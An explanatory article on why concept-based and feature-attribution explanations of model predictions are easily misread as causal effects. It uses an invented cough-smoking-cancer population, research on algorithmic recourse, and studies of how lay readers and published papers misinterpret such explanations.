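# Correlated concepts mistaken for causes in explanations of model predictions

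## Concepts, explanations and causal effects

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's prediction in terms of properties that people can name and recognise. If a model predicts that a patient has lung cancer, the explanation might consist of two concepts, "cough" and "smoker", each with a score for how much it matters. Coughing is a sign of lung cancer, and stopping the cough does not prevent the disease, but a reader could easily conclude from the explanation that treating the cough would lower the patient's risk. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores et al., 2025) uses this example to show how such explanations mislead.

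Whether a reader may draw a conclusion of this kind depends on what the scores measure and on what causes what in the world.

### Concepts and concept detectors

Most models work on inputs that mean little to a person, such as the brightness of single pixels. A concept is a property of the kind people talk about, such as "striped", "bone spur" or "smoker". In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) formally define a concept as a function that gives every possible input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), with values in between for degrees.

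The survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) includes a narrower definition from Poeta and colleagues, in which concepts are features "important for the model's decision-making process". Under this definition, a property that the model ignores would not count as a concept, but someone who checks an explanation needs to ask whether the model uses "cough" at all. The definition from Kůr and colleagues does not assume that the model uses the concept.

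A model has no direct access to concepts, so it needs a concept detector to estimate from the input whether a concept is present. The detector is either part of the model or a separate classifier added to it. Researchers mark estimates with a hat, so ĉ is the detector's estimate of c, the true value of the concept (for example, whether the patient coughs). Similarly, ŷ is the model's prediction of y, the actual outcome.

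### Three forms of explanation

Some models have the concepts built in. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks that first predict a set of concepts and then predict the outcome from those concepts alone:

ŷ = f(g(x))

Here x is the input, g turns it into concept estimates, and f turns the estimates into a prediction. One of their models graded the severity of arthritis from knee x-rays by first estimating ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another identified 200 bird species by first estimating 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The models lost little accuracy by using concepts. On the x-rays, the best bottleneck models had a slightly smaller error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441). On the birds, the best one misclassified 19.9% of pictures, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

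When f is a weighted sum, as it was for the birds, the weights can serve as the explanation. Each weight is then a concept score, a measure of how much the concept matters. For the x-rays, f was a small neural network, which has no single weight per concept. A radiologist can still change one concept estimate by hand, for instance from "bone spur" to "no bone spur", and see how the prediction changes.

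Most networks have no such layer of concepts, and for these Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. A network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. The method takes examples of a concept, finds the direction in the space of activations that sets them apart from random examples, and tests whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for a class:

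TCAV score = share of the inputs in a class for which ∇h(a) · v > 0

In this formula, a stands for the activations that an input produces, v for the concept's direction, and h for the rest of the network, which computes the class score from the activations. The gradient ∇h(a) measures how fast the class score changes as the activations change. If the score of "striped" for the class "zebra" is 1, a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for every zebra picture tested. This step changes the activations inside the network and leaves the picture unchanged.

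A third approach does ask what would happen if the concept itself changed. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a concept's effect as the difference between two averages:

effect on the prediction = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

Here f is the whole model, E is the average over inputs, and "do" means that someone sets the concept from outside. Goyal and colleagues illustrate this with street pictures in which cars and bicycles usually appear together. If editing out the cars leaves a classifier's score for "bicycle" practically unchanged, then "car" has almost no effect on the prediction, however often the two appear together. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) pairs this average with an individual effect, which compares the model's output for one text with its output for the same text after a change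 in one concept. The average explains the model's behaviour across a whole set of inputs (a global explanation), and the individual effect explains a single prediction (a local explanation).

Toker and colleagues list other families of methods, including some that erase a concept from a model's activations and some that compare matched inputs. All are meant to estimate how strongly a concept influences the model's output. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the prediction depends on and how strongly.

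A faithful explanation can still mislead a patient, because the prediction and the outcome have different causes. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) point out that the input always causes the prediction but rarely causes the outcome. For example, an x-ray image does not cause arthritis. Retouching the image to remove a bone spur may well change the prediction, but it does not change the knee. A concept's effect on the prediction (how much the model's output changes when the concept changes in the input) is therefore a different quantity from its effect on the outcome (how much the outcome changes when the concept changes in the world). Koh and colleagues state explicitly that their edits concern only the effect on the prediction. A diagram of a bottleneck model can hide this difference, because the arrows from each concept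 to the outcome represent steps in a computation but look like the arrows in a causal diagram.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. A simple graph for the lung cancer case has arrows from smoking to coughing and from smoking to cancer. In this graph, smoking is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate although neither causes the other.

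A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which fixes how the variable's value comes about from its causes and from chance:

smoker = u₀
cough = F₁(smoker, u₁)
cancer = F₂(smoker, u₂)

The u terms stand for everything outside the model, such as infections, genes and luck. Coughing does not appear in the equation for cancer. (A tumour can make people cough too, but that would only add an arrow into "cough", and there would still be none from "cough" to "cancer".)

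With these equations we can state exactly how seeing differs from doing. P(cancer | cough = 0) is the probability of cancer among people who don't cough. It is lower than in the whole population because fewer of these people smoke. P(cancer | do(cough = 0)) is the probability of cancer if someone stopped everyone's cough, say with a perfect medicine. In the model, this intervention replaces the equation for coughing with the constant 0, which removes the arrow from smoking to coughing and leaves the other equations unchanged. The same people still smoke, so the probability of cancer in the population does not change.

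Setting "smoker" to 0 would lower both coughing and cancer. Goyal and colleagues instead assume that one concept can change while all the others stay the same, so a patient who had never smoked would keep the smoker's cough. Toker and colleagues let the change pass through the causal graph, with the chance terms fixed, so the cough also disappears if smoking caused it. Their procedure yields a counterfactual input in the strict sense, a version of the input in which one concept has a new value and everything else is as it would then have been. The two procedures can give the same concept different effects. Neither is a mistake, but a reader needs to know which one produced a score.

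A harmful treatment can look beneficial when its effect is judged from observation rather than intervention. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give an example with an invented drug. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to the disease. All resistant patients survive with the drug, and 70% survive without it. The drug kills all the other patients, 30% of whom would have survived without it. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, and only resistant patients have high blood pressure, so most patients who take it are resistant.

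Hospital records would show that 74% of treated patients survived, compared with 32% of untreated ones. Yet only 25% of patients would survive if doctors gave everyone the drug, compared with 40% if they gave it to no one. The drug looks helpful in the records because about three quarters of the people who took it were already resistant. A model trained on these records to predict survival would correctly associate taking the drug with survival, but a health official who recommended the drug on that basis would cause more deaths.

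### Pearl's three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning*. The lowest level, association, concerns what can be inferred about one variable from observing another, such as inferring a disease from a symptom, and is typically written P(y | x). The second level, intervention, concerns the effect of changing a variable, such as whether taking aspirin will make a headache go away, and is written P(y | do(x)). The highest level, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped a headache.

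In the example of the invented drug, about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had received it. Only about 11% of the untreated patients who survived would still have survived with it. No trial could measure these figures directly, since nobody can treat a patient who has already died untreated.

Pearl's rule is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general version, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which states that for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one level is not enough to answer questions at the next. In their example, records of whether patients received a treatment and whether they recovered look like two unrelated coin tosses. They describe two models that produce exactly these records. In one, the treatment does nothing, and half of all patients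 would recover if everyone received it. In the other, three quarters would. More data of the same kind could therefore never distinguish the two models.

The same holds for concepts and models. Two things can be correlated because the first causes the second or because a confounder causes both, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* about research on the inner workings of language models. An intervention can separate the two explanations.

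There is a way up from one level to the next without an experiment, but it requires knowledge that the data do not contain. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe the whole field as one that needs assumptions beyond those of a purely associational analysis. If an analyst knows that a variable Z accounts for all the confounding between X and Y, then a standard formula gives the effect of an intervention from records alone:

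P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z), summed over the values z

In the drug example, blood pressure can serve as Z. About 24% of patients have high blood pressure, and all of those patients who take the drug survive. Among the other 76%, fewer than 2% of those who take it survive. Weighting the two survival rates by group size gives 25%, the true survival rate if everyone were treated. The calculation is valid only because doctors in the example look at blood pressure and nothing else related to resistance. In the three-variable case for which Pearl presents the formula, no data could confirm or refute its assumptions.

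Most predictive models are built without such assumptions. Their developers adjust them until the predictions match recorded outcomes, and any concept that improves the match is useful, whatever the reason for the correlation. Pearl adds that the choice of training objective does not change this, as long as the objective is a property of the observed data. The same applies to concept bottleneck models. Koh and colleagues imagine one that predicts arthritis partly from swelling. Inducing swelling in a patient would not cause arthritis, but the two are correlated, so correcting the model's estimate of swelling can make its predictions more accurate. A good prediction alone is therefore no evidence of what would happen to the outcome if someone changed a concept used to make the prediction.

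## The cough and smoking example in numbers

De Felice and colleagues use the concepts "cough" and "smoker" to warn of "the false interpretation that reducing coughing could reduce cancer risk". They attribute this error to the structure of ordinary concept bottleneck models, which treats every concept as a direct cause of the outcome, and they propose a model organised by a causal graph instead. Their example has no numbers, but adding some makes it possible to compare how the prediction and the patient's cancer risk each change when a cough goes away.

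### Ten thousand invented people

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 30% of people smoke, and that 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have lung cancer. Among people with cancer, 80% cough. Among people without cancer, 40% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers cough. The causal graph is the earlier one plus an arrow from cancer to coughing.

A population of 10,000 then includes 3,000 smokers, of whom 300 have cancer. A cough is present in 240 of the smokers with cancer and 1,080 of the 2,700 without it. The same calculation for the 7,000 non-smokers completes the table.

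| Group | People | With cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers who cough | 1,320 | 240 | 18.2% |
| Smokers who don't cough | 1,680 | 60 | 3.6% |
| Non-smokers who cough | 749 | 56 | 7.5% |
| Non-smokers who don't cough | 6,251 | 14 | 0.2% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 370 | 3.7% |

Altogether, 2,069 people cough, and 296 of them (14.3%) have cancer. Of the 7,931 people who don't cough, 74 (0.9%) have cancer. Cancer is therefore about 15 times as common among people who cough.

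A medicine that stopped every cough and did nothing else would leave the cancer rate as it was, because the same people would still smoke:

P(cancer | do(cough = 0)) = 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1% = 3.7%

If a harmless irritant made everyone cough instead, the answer would again be 3.7%.

### A well-calibrated model and one patient

Suppose a developer trains a model on records from this population and gives it accurate values for both concepts. With enough data, the model's prediction for each person will be the share in the last column of the table, which is the best possible prediction from these two concepts alone. This model is calibrated, meaning that 18.2% of the people assigned a risk of 18.2% have cancer.

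The model predicts 18.2% for a smoker who coughs. If she takes the medicine and her cough stops, the prediction falls fivefold to 3.6%. Her risk is still 18.2%, because the medicine has done nothing to any tumour she may have and her earlier cough is still evidence of one. The 3.6% figure doesn't apply to her because it was correct for smokers who had no cough to suppress.

### Four questions about a concept

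"How much does coughing matter?" can mean at least four things. It can refer to the association (the difference in cancer rates between people who cough and people who don't), the effect of coughing on the outcome, its effect on the prediction when the other concepts are held fixed, or its effect on the prediction when the other concepts change in response. The answers for the invented population are below, in percentage points.

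| Question | Cough | Smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 13.4 | 9.0 |
| Effect on the outcome | 0 | 9.0 |
| Effect on the prediction, other concept fixed | 9.5 | 4.9 |
| Effect on the prediction, other concept responding | 9.5 | 9.0 |

Removing a cough from the input lowers the prediction by 14.6 points for a smoker and by 7.3 points for a non-smoker. Since 30% of people smoke, the average drop is 0.3 × 14.6 + 0.7 × 7.3 = 9.5 points. This average is the same whether or not smoking is allowed to change in response to removing the cough, because stopping a cough doesn't change whether someone smokes.

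For smoking, holding the cough fixed makes a large difference. With the cough held fixed, changing "smoker" to "non-smoker" lowers the prediction by 10.7 points for people who cough and by 3.35 points for people who don't. About 20.7% of people cough, so the average drop is 4.9 points. But smoking also makes people cough. In this population, 44% of smokers cough, compared with 10.7% of non-smokers. If coughing changes along with smoking, the average prediction is 10.0% when everyone smokes and 1.0% when no one does, a difference of 9.0 points. Holding the cough fixed leaves out almost half of this difference, because the model uses the cough as part of its information about the harm of smoking.

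Letting the other concept respond makes smoking's score match its effect on the outcome but leaves coughing's score unchanged. In both versions, an explanation that ranks concepts by their effect on the prediction would put "cough" first, although coughing has no effect on the outcome.

A concept can affect the prediction even when it has no association with the outcome. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) describes a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In its simplified formula, blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. Without the noise, a reading of 129 fits both a healthy person who ate 110 units and a diabetic who ate 10. For any given reading, a good model therefore predicts a lower probability of diabetes after a larger breakfast. A reader who mistakes this effect for a causal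 one might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

In this example, carbohydrate is neither associated with diabetes nor a cause of it. It lowers the prediction only because glucose is held fixed. If glucose can change too, a larger breakfast also raises the glucose reading, which raises the prediction. For a calibrated model, the two effects cancel on average, and the mean prediction stays at 15%, the share of people with diabetes. Letting other concepts change removes the misleading score for breakfast but not the one for coughing, because coughing is a sign of cancer regardless of the model's other inputs.

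### The reader's argument

To get from the explanation to the conclusion that treating a cough would lower the risk of cancer, a reader needs three premises:

1. The concept detector named "cough" responds to coughing.
2. The model's prediction depends on that concept.
3. The prediction still tracks the outcome after someone acts on the concept.

Therefore, acting on the cough changes the risk of cancer.

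The argument is valid. If stopping a cough changes the detector's output, and that output changes the prediction, then stopping a cough changes the prediction. If the prediction still tracks the outcome, the risk must have changed too. But in the invented population, stopping a cough does not change the risk, so at least one premise must be false.

The third premise fails, as comparing the average prediction with the actual cancer rate shows. The detector is not at fault, since the model detects coughing without error, and the second premise holds, since coughing changes the prediction by 9.5 points on average. In the two rows about smoking, coughing changes with smoking. "Never smokes" there means the person has never smoked, because the example doesn't cover the risk that remains after quitting.

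| Action | Average prediction | Actual cancer rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| A medicine stops every cough | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| An irritant makes everyone cough | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| No one ever smokes | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Everyone smokes | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Models are usually tested on patients whose records they have not seen, which checks only the first row. A hospital could test this model on a million new patients and find it perfectly calibrated, as long as their coughs had the usual causes. Coughing and cancer are correlated because smoking and tumours cause coughs. When a medicine determines who coughs, that correlation disappears, but the model still relies on it.

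In other models, premises 1 and 2 can fail too. An explanation may name a concept that the detector doesn't track, or one that the model doesn't use. This example has neither fault. The detector is perfect, the scores are exact and the predictions are as accurate as they can be, but the reader still reaches a false conclusion.

### Changing the prediction and nothing else

Researchers have studied the failure of the third premise mostly in work on algorithmic recourse. Recourse is advice to people who received an unfavourable decision from a model, such as a refused loan, about what they could change to get a better one. A common method, the counterfactual explanation, is to find the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision.

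König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish between acceptance, where such advice changes the model's decision, and improvement, where it changes the outcome itself. Their main example closely resembles the cough medicine example. A hospital uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid, based on whether they are vaccinated and whether they have symptoms. In the simulation, half of the visitors are vaccinated. Of these, 91% are free of Covid, compared with 9% of the unvaccinated. Symptoms match infection in 95% of cases.

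A model trained on 2,000 simulated visitors admits everyone without symptoms, vaccinated or not. Suppressing symptoms is easier than getting vaccinated, so the standard methods recommend that rejected visitors suppress them, for example with cough drops. All visitors who do this are admitted, but it doesn't change whether they are infected. The model's accuracy for these visitors falls from about 95% to about 5%.

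In a more detailed Covid simulation with seven variables, counterfactual explanations led to acceptance in 100% of cases and improvement in 0%. König and colleagues also tested their own method, which recommends only actions that probably change the outcome. When they required a 95% chance of improvement, 95% of people improved and 95% gained acceptance, but the actions took roughly three times as much effort. In another simulation, where every feature was a cause of the outcome, counterfactual explanations improved the outcome for 41% of people, even though the method still considered only the prediction. The method aims to move people just past the model's 50% threshold, so one would expect about half of them to improve.

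The same paper proves a result that helps explain the two smoking rows in the table above. If no unmeasured factor confounds the variables, acting on the causes of an outcome doesn't change the relationship between the features and the outcome, so an optimal model stays accurate. The model is not guaranteed to stay accurate if the action is on a symptom instead.

Whether changing a concept improves the outcome also depends on how someone changes it. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines gaming as changing the prediction without changing the outcome. It shows that a model can encourage real improvement even if it uses only an effect of the outcome, provided that the easiest way to change this effect involves changing a cause of the outcome. If there were no cough medicine and people could avoid coughing only by never smoking, a model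 that rewarded the absence of a cough would also encourage people not to smoke, and not smoking would lower their risk. The paper also proves that any procedure for designing models that encourage improvement must solve a causal inference problem.

Advice that changes only the prediction may stop working if many people follow it and the owner then retrains the model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that favours job applicants who are active on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Applicants can generate activity automatically, which makes them look more skilled without teaching them anything. Once enough of them do so, a retrained model will stop rewarding activity. In an experiment based on college admissions data, the share of advice-followers whom the model accepted fell by nearly 80% after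 retraining, both for counterfactual explanations and for a causal method that targets only the prediction, but it did not fall for methods that target improvement.

The same would happen with the cough medicine. If all 2,069 people who cough took it, nobody would cough any more, and a model retrained on the new records could distinguish people only by smoking. It would predict 10% for every smoker, including the patient whose prediction was 3.6% before the retraining.

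In another example from König and colleagues, having a degree is a true cause of being qualified for a job, but so is personal autonomy, which the model can't observe. The model gives applicants with a degree a 55% chance of being qualified. It rejects only people who have neither a degree nor any GitHub activity, all of whom are low in autonomy. If they get degrees, only about 18% of them become qualified. A degree helps them, as a reader of the explanation would expect, but far less than the prediction suggests. The third premise can therefore fail partly as well as completely.

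Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* that existing recourse methods typically still aim only to change the model's prediction. They give the example of a person who opens dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. They propose a method that instead traces each action's effects on other features and on the outcome through a causal graph, which someone must supply. In one of their loan simulations, they ruled out direct action on savings, but savings still changed substantially because people acted on other features that influence them.

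### True to the model or true to the data

A developer could object that the explanation in the cough example is correct because it describes only the model. It gives coughing a large score, and the model does respond strongly to coughing. On this view, a reader who draws conclusions about cancer from the explanation has misread it.

This is a correct defence of the explanation, since the scores are faithful. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) take the same position on scores for input features in general in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output and explicitly set aside causal relations outside the computer. To keep these separate, they use one variable for a person's true feature and another for the value entered into the algorithm.

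However, this defence doesn't support the reader's conclusion. A faithful explanation supports the premise that the prediction depends on coughing, but it doesn't show whether the prediction would still track the outcome after treatment. Saying that the explanation "concerns only the model" also doesn't determine what a score should be, because smoking's effect on the same model's prediction is 4.9 or 9.0 points, depending on whether coughing is allowed to change in response.

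Researchers have had a related dispute about Shapley values, a popular way of dividing a prediction among the features behind it. The method starts from the average prediction and reveals a person's features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for how much revealing it changes the expected prediction, averaged over all possible orders. The dispute is over how to fill in the features still hidden at each step. The "interventional" version takes their values from the whole population, while the "observational" version takes them only from people who share the features already revealed.

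The choice between observational and interventional scores matters most when features are correlated. Janzing and colleagues consider a model that copies its first input and ignores its second, in a population where the two are always equal. Observational scores give the second input half of the credit, while interventional scores give it none. They conclude that the interventional scores are correct. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the right choice depends on the application. They call interventional scores "true to the model" and observational scores "true to the data", and test each kind on a task that should suit it.

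For the first task, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. They then changed each applicant's features to the average value, one after another, starting with the highest-scoring feature. Predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional scores. But they measured only predicted risk. In recourse terms, the experiment tested acceptance and did not show whether the applicants would have become better at repaying.

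The second task was to find the genes behind a response to cancer drugs. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response as a sum of 40 of them plus noise. Observational scores recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit over groups of correlated genes, including some the model had dropped. But the response was computed from the genes, so no gene could be an effect of it, as the cough is an effect of the outcome in the smoking example. The result therefore doesn't show that being true to the data brings a score closer to causes in the world when some features are effects of the outcome.

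In the invented population, the prediction for a smoker who coughs is 18.2%, 14.5 points above the average of 3.7%. The two versions divide these 14.5 points as follows.

| Step | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal the cough first | 3.7% → 10.7% | 3.7% → 14.3% |
| Reveal the cough after smoking | 6.6% → 18.2% | 10.0% → 18.2% |
| Average credit for the cough | 9.3 points | 9.4 points |
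| Average credit for smoking | 5.2 points | 5.1 points |

The two versions agree so closely only by coincidence, but there is a reason both give coughing a large positive score. One is true to the model and the other is true to the data, but the data also contain a strong correlation between coughing and cancer. Neither version was designed to measure the effect of a treatment. The name "interventional" is misleading here because the intervention is on the model's input, not on the patient.

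Martin and Haufe's remedy for the breakfast example doesn't help with the cough either. Their version of the Shapley value intervenes on the other features but only observes the feature it scores. This removes the false credit for breakfast, but the cough's credit remains at 9.4 points because observing a cough gives information about cancer.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the methods that divide a prediction among input features. They write that most of these methods measure associations, and that the results become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that hold even less often. They call confusing these scores with causal effects a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings.

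### Legitimate and false uses of the cough

"Cough" is still a reasonable concept for the model to use. Suppose a hospital can scan 2,069 people for lung cancer. If it chooses them at random, it can expect to find about 77 of the 370 cancers. If it scans the people who cough, it finds 296. A doctor who learns that a smoker has a cough is also right to raise the estimated risk from 10% to 18.2%. These uses don't need the third premise, because nobody is trying to change the cough.

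Correcting a mistake in the records is also legitimate, as in the swelling and arthritis example. If a nurse forgot to enter a smoker's cough, adding it raises the prediction from 3.6% to 18.2% and makes it more accurate. Giving a patient cough medicine changes the same entry from cough to no cough and makes the prediction less accurate. No one could tell from the model's output alone whether the entry changed because of a correction or a treatment.

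People may also need a faithful explanation to challenge a decision. König and colleagues (2022) imagine someone who is refused entry to an event because a model associates their country of origin with Covid. This person needs to know what the decision depended on, even though advising them to move to another country would be useless. An explanation for this purpose should be true to the model, whereas advice on what to do should be true to the process that produces the outcome. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) makes a similar distinction between auditing a model and advising the people it affects.

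Treating the cough to prevent cancer would be a mistake. If all 2,069 people who cough took the medicine, the predicted number of cancers among them would fall from 296 to 49, but the actual number would stay at 296. The treatment could also do harm. Suppose the hospital scans everyone whose predicted risk is above 5%. Before the treatment, it would scan exactly the people who cough and find 296 cancers. After the treatment, no one's predicted risk would be above 3.6%, so the hospital would scan nobody and find no cancers.

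## How people read these explanations

The cough example depends on readers taking an explanation of a prediction as advice on what to change. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, the psychologists Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether people do this. They ran two online experiments with lay people in the UK and Ireland, using an imaginary AI system that predicted salaries.

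### The salary experiments

In the first experiment, 93 people imagined that a friend called Tom wanted advice on how to earn more, and considered nine factors one at a time. Some factors, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise a salary, while others, such as an office plant or a smart watch, have little to do with it. Expensive clothes and a rented penthouse are more likely to result from a high salary than to cause one.

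Tešić and Hahn randomly assigned participants to three groups. The control group read nothing about AI. The second group read that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third group read the same, plus a counterfactual explanation for each factor. For example, they read that if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect people with the factor to earn more, and whether they would recommend it to Tom in the hope of a higher salary.

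The explanations made people more willing to recommend the factors. Chance alone would produce so large a difference from each of the other groups less than once in a thousand such experiments (p < .001 for each comparison). The prediction without explanations made no significant difference (p = .74).

Reading about the AI system changed people's beliefs about how well the factors predict salary, but the explanations did not change those beliefs significantly further (p = .36). With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Still, the explanations seem to have changed what people would advise more than what they took to be evidence of a high salary. This is the step from prediction to action in the three-premise argument.

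The increase came from the other seven factors, most of which are poor ways to raise a salary. Ratings of the sensible recommendations, to get a degree or change sector, did not differ significantly between the groups, perhaps because they were already high. The increase was also small, as group membership was associated with about 3% of the variation in ratings (eta squared = .03). People largely kept to what they already knew about salaries and still gave an office plant low ratings.

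The second group read that they did not know how important each factor was to the system, whereas the third group learned that each factor alone could reverse the prediction. The third group therefore had more information about the system as well as suggestive wording, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Another group given the same information as scores would have helped, since most concept-based explanations consist of scores.

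The second experiment repeated the first with 271 people and tested a warning. Half of the participants saw a note about correlation and causation, first on a separate page and again before the questions. In the note, those who were shown explanations read that AI systems learn correlations, that a correlated factor need not cause a higher salary, and that the explanations also described only correlations. Explanations again raised recommendations when there was no note, but recommendations were significantly lower with the note (p = .01) and about the same as among people who saw only the prediction.

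This time, however, people who saw only the prediction were no longer a neutral comparison. Knowing that an AI system used a factor was enough to raise their recommendations above those of the control group, who had read nothing about AI, and the warning did not significantly reduce that increase (p = .39). The warning cancelled the additional influence of the explanations, but people who read both the explanations and the warning still recommended the factors significantly more than the control group did.

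Most adults know something about salary. Tešić and Hahn expect at least as large an effect in less familiar domains, because explanations reliably raised recommendations for factors that people thought were only weakly related to salary. A patient, for example, usually knows less about what causes a disease than about what leads to a high salary. But each explanation in the experiments named a single factor, and Tešić and Hahn suggest that more complex explanations may influence people less. Concept-based explanations often list many concepts at once, so it is hard to guess how large their effect would be.

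### Filling the gaps in an explanation

There is some evidence that people also read importance scores as causal. *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for end users, showed participants bar charts of each feature's importance to a prediction. Participants tended to treat the most important features as the first ones to act on. The study calls this a causal illusion and suggests that designers warn users about it.

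Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, looked more closely at how such readings arise. They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning, for 70 to 90 minutes each, about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each participant saw three explanations of one applicant's score:

- feature scores, which divide the prediction among the applicant's features
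- a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest changes that would produce a better score
- response curves, which show how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed fixed

For each explanation, the interviewers asked which features mattered most, whether a feature had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what the applicant could change to get a better score. No single explanation contained the answers to all four questions. Participants mostly read the information in an explanation correctly. When an answer was missing, they rarely noticed and instead made an assumption about how the explanation worked.

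When reading the feature scores, four of the nine participants assumed that a score's sign and size showed what would happen if the feature changed. One reasoned that, for features with negative scores, "their values were low and we need to increase them". But a feature can also lower a prediction because its value is too high, as having too many loans might. Seven participants assumed that the features in the smallest set of changes were the most important for the original prediction. All nine judged a feature's importance by the shape or steepness of its response curve.

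Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, because readers cannot interpret them without knowing details they hide. More information did not reliably help. When participants saw all three explanations together, they often stuck with a favourite and took the others as confirmation when they seemed to agree. Many misreadings also persisted when a chatbot answered each question with a suitable explanation, because it never told people why their first inference was wrong.

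The team then built a chatbot that does so, and tested it online with 316 people. Participants saw either feature scores or response curves. One third had only a short note about what the explanation shows. Another third could also question a chatbot that pointed out when the explanation couldn't support an answer. For the rest, the chatbot also supplied an explanation that could support one. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. For six of these, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of those six answered correctly.

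| Help before the test | Feature scores | Response curves |
|---|---|---|
| Short note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot points out limits and supplies another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who used a chatbot also spent about six minutes longer on the study, so some of the gain over the short note may come from extra practice. Their accuracy also rose on the four questions that the explanation did answer, from 67.6% to about 80% for feature scores. It would have fallen if they had simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often.

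Participants in this study only had to judge what the model would predict, not whether an applicant would become better at repaying debts, so their errors were about the model's predictions. Of the questions they asked the chatbots, 77.5% could not be answered from the explanation they were given. Among people shown feature scores, the most common of these questions were about what to change.

### Professionals and published papers

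Trained professionals also make such errors. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a study of data scientists who used SHAP, a popular software package that computes Shapley values. Many misunderstood what its output represents but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use.

Evidence about clinicians is less direct. In interviews for *What Clinicians Want* (2019), clinicians saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, and wanted to see features that agreed with current medical evidence. Patients may take such an explanation as a medical reason, although it only explains a prediction. A survey of 435 people at an international conference on blood transfusion tested whether people interpret a model causally, but it used a statistical model rather than an AI explanation. The model's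 variables were selected automatically for their predictive value, and 60% of respondents agreed with a causal interpretation of the model.

In *Prediction or causality?*, Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021) reviewed 180 observational studies from leading journals in six medical fields. Of the 47 studies that aimed to predict an outcome, 14 (30%) interpreted the predictors causally. Many of the 14 identified modifiable predictors and suggested changing them to improve patients' prospects. One study presented a risk score for dementia and concluded that a high body mass index had some protective effect.

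The rate was higher in a narrower set of papers. *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature* (Romo, Barcellini and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies of drug-resistant tuberculosis, 30 of which had a predictive question or used predictive methods. Half of the 30 interpreted predictors as causes, and 19 (63%) proposed interventions to change them. Some of these proposals may be good, because a predictor can also be a cause and other research may have shown that it is. The reviewers counted conclusions that a study's design didn't support, whether or not they were true.

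Such mistakes can have consequences outside the journals. Romo and colleagues mention the idea that smoking protects against coronavirus infection, which arose partly because people read estimates from predictive studies as causal. This idea led to unproductive research on nicotine and possibly to more smoking during the pandemic.

The largest count of how researchers read explanations of machine-learning models comes from business research. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME (a method that approximates a model near one case with a simple weighted sum). Of these papers, 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the real outcome, not just about the prediction. In leading journals the share was 16.1% (9 of 56 papers), which implies about 54% in the rest. One paper, for example, used SHAP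 to identify what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and recommended actions to managers on that basis.

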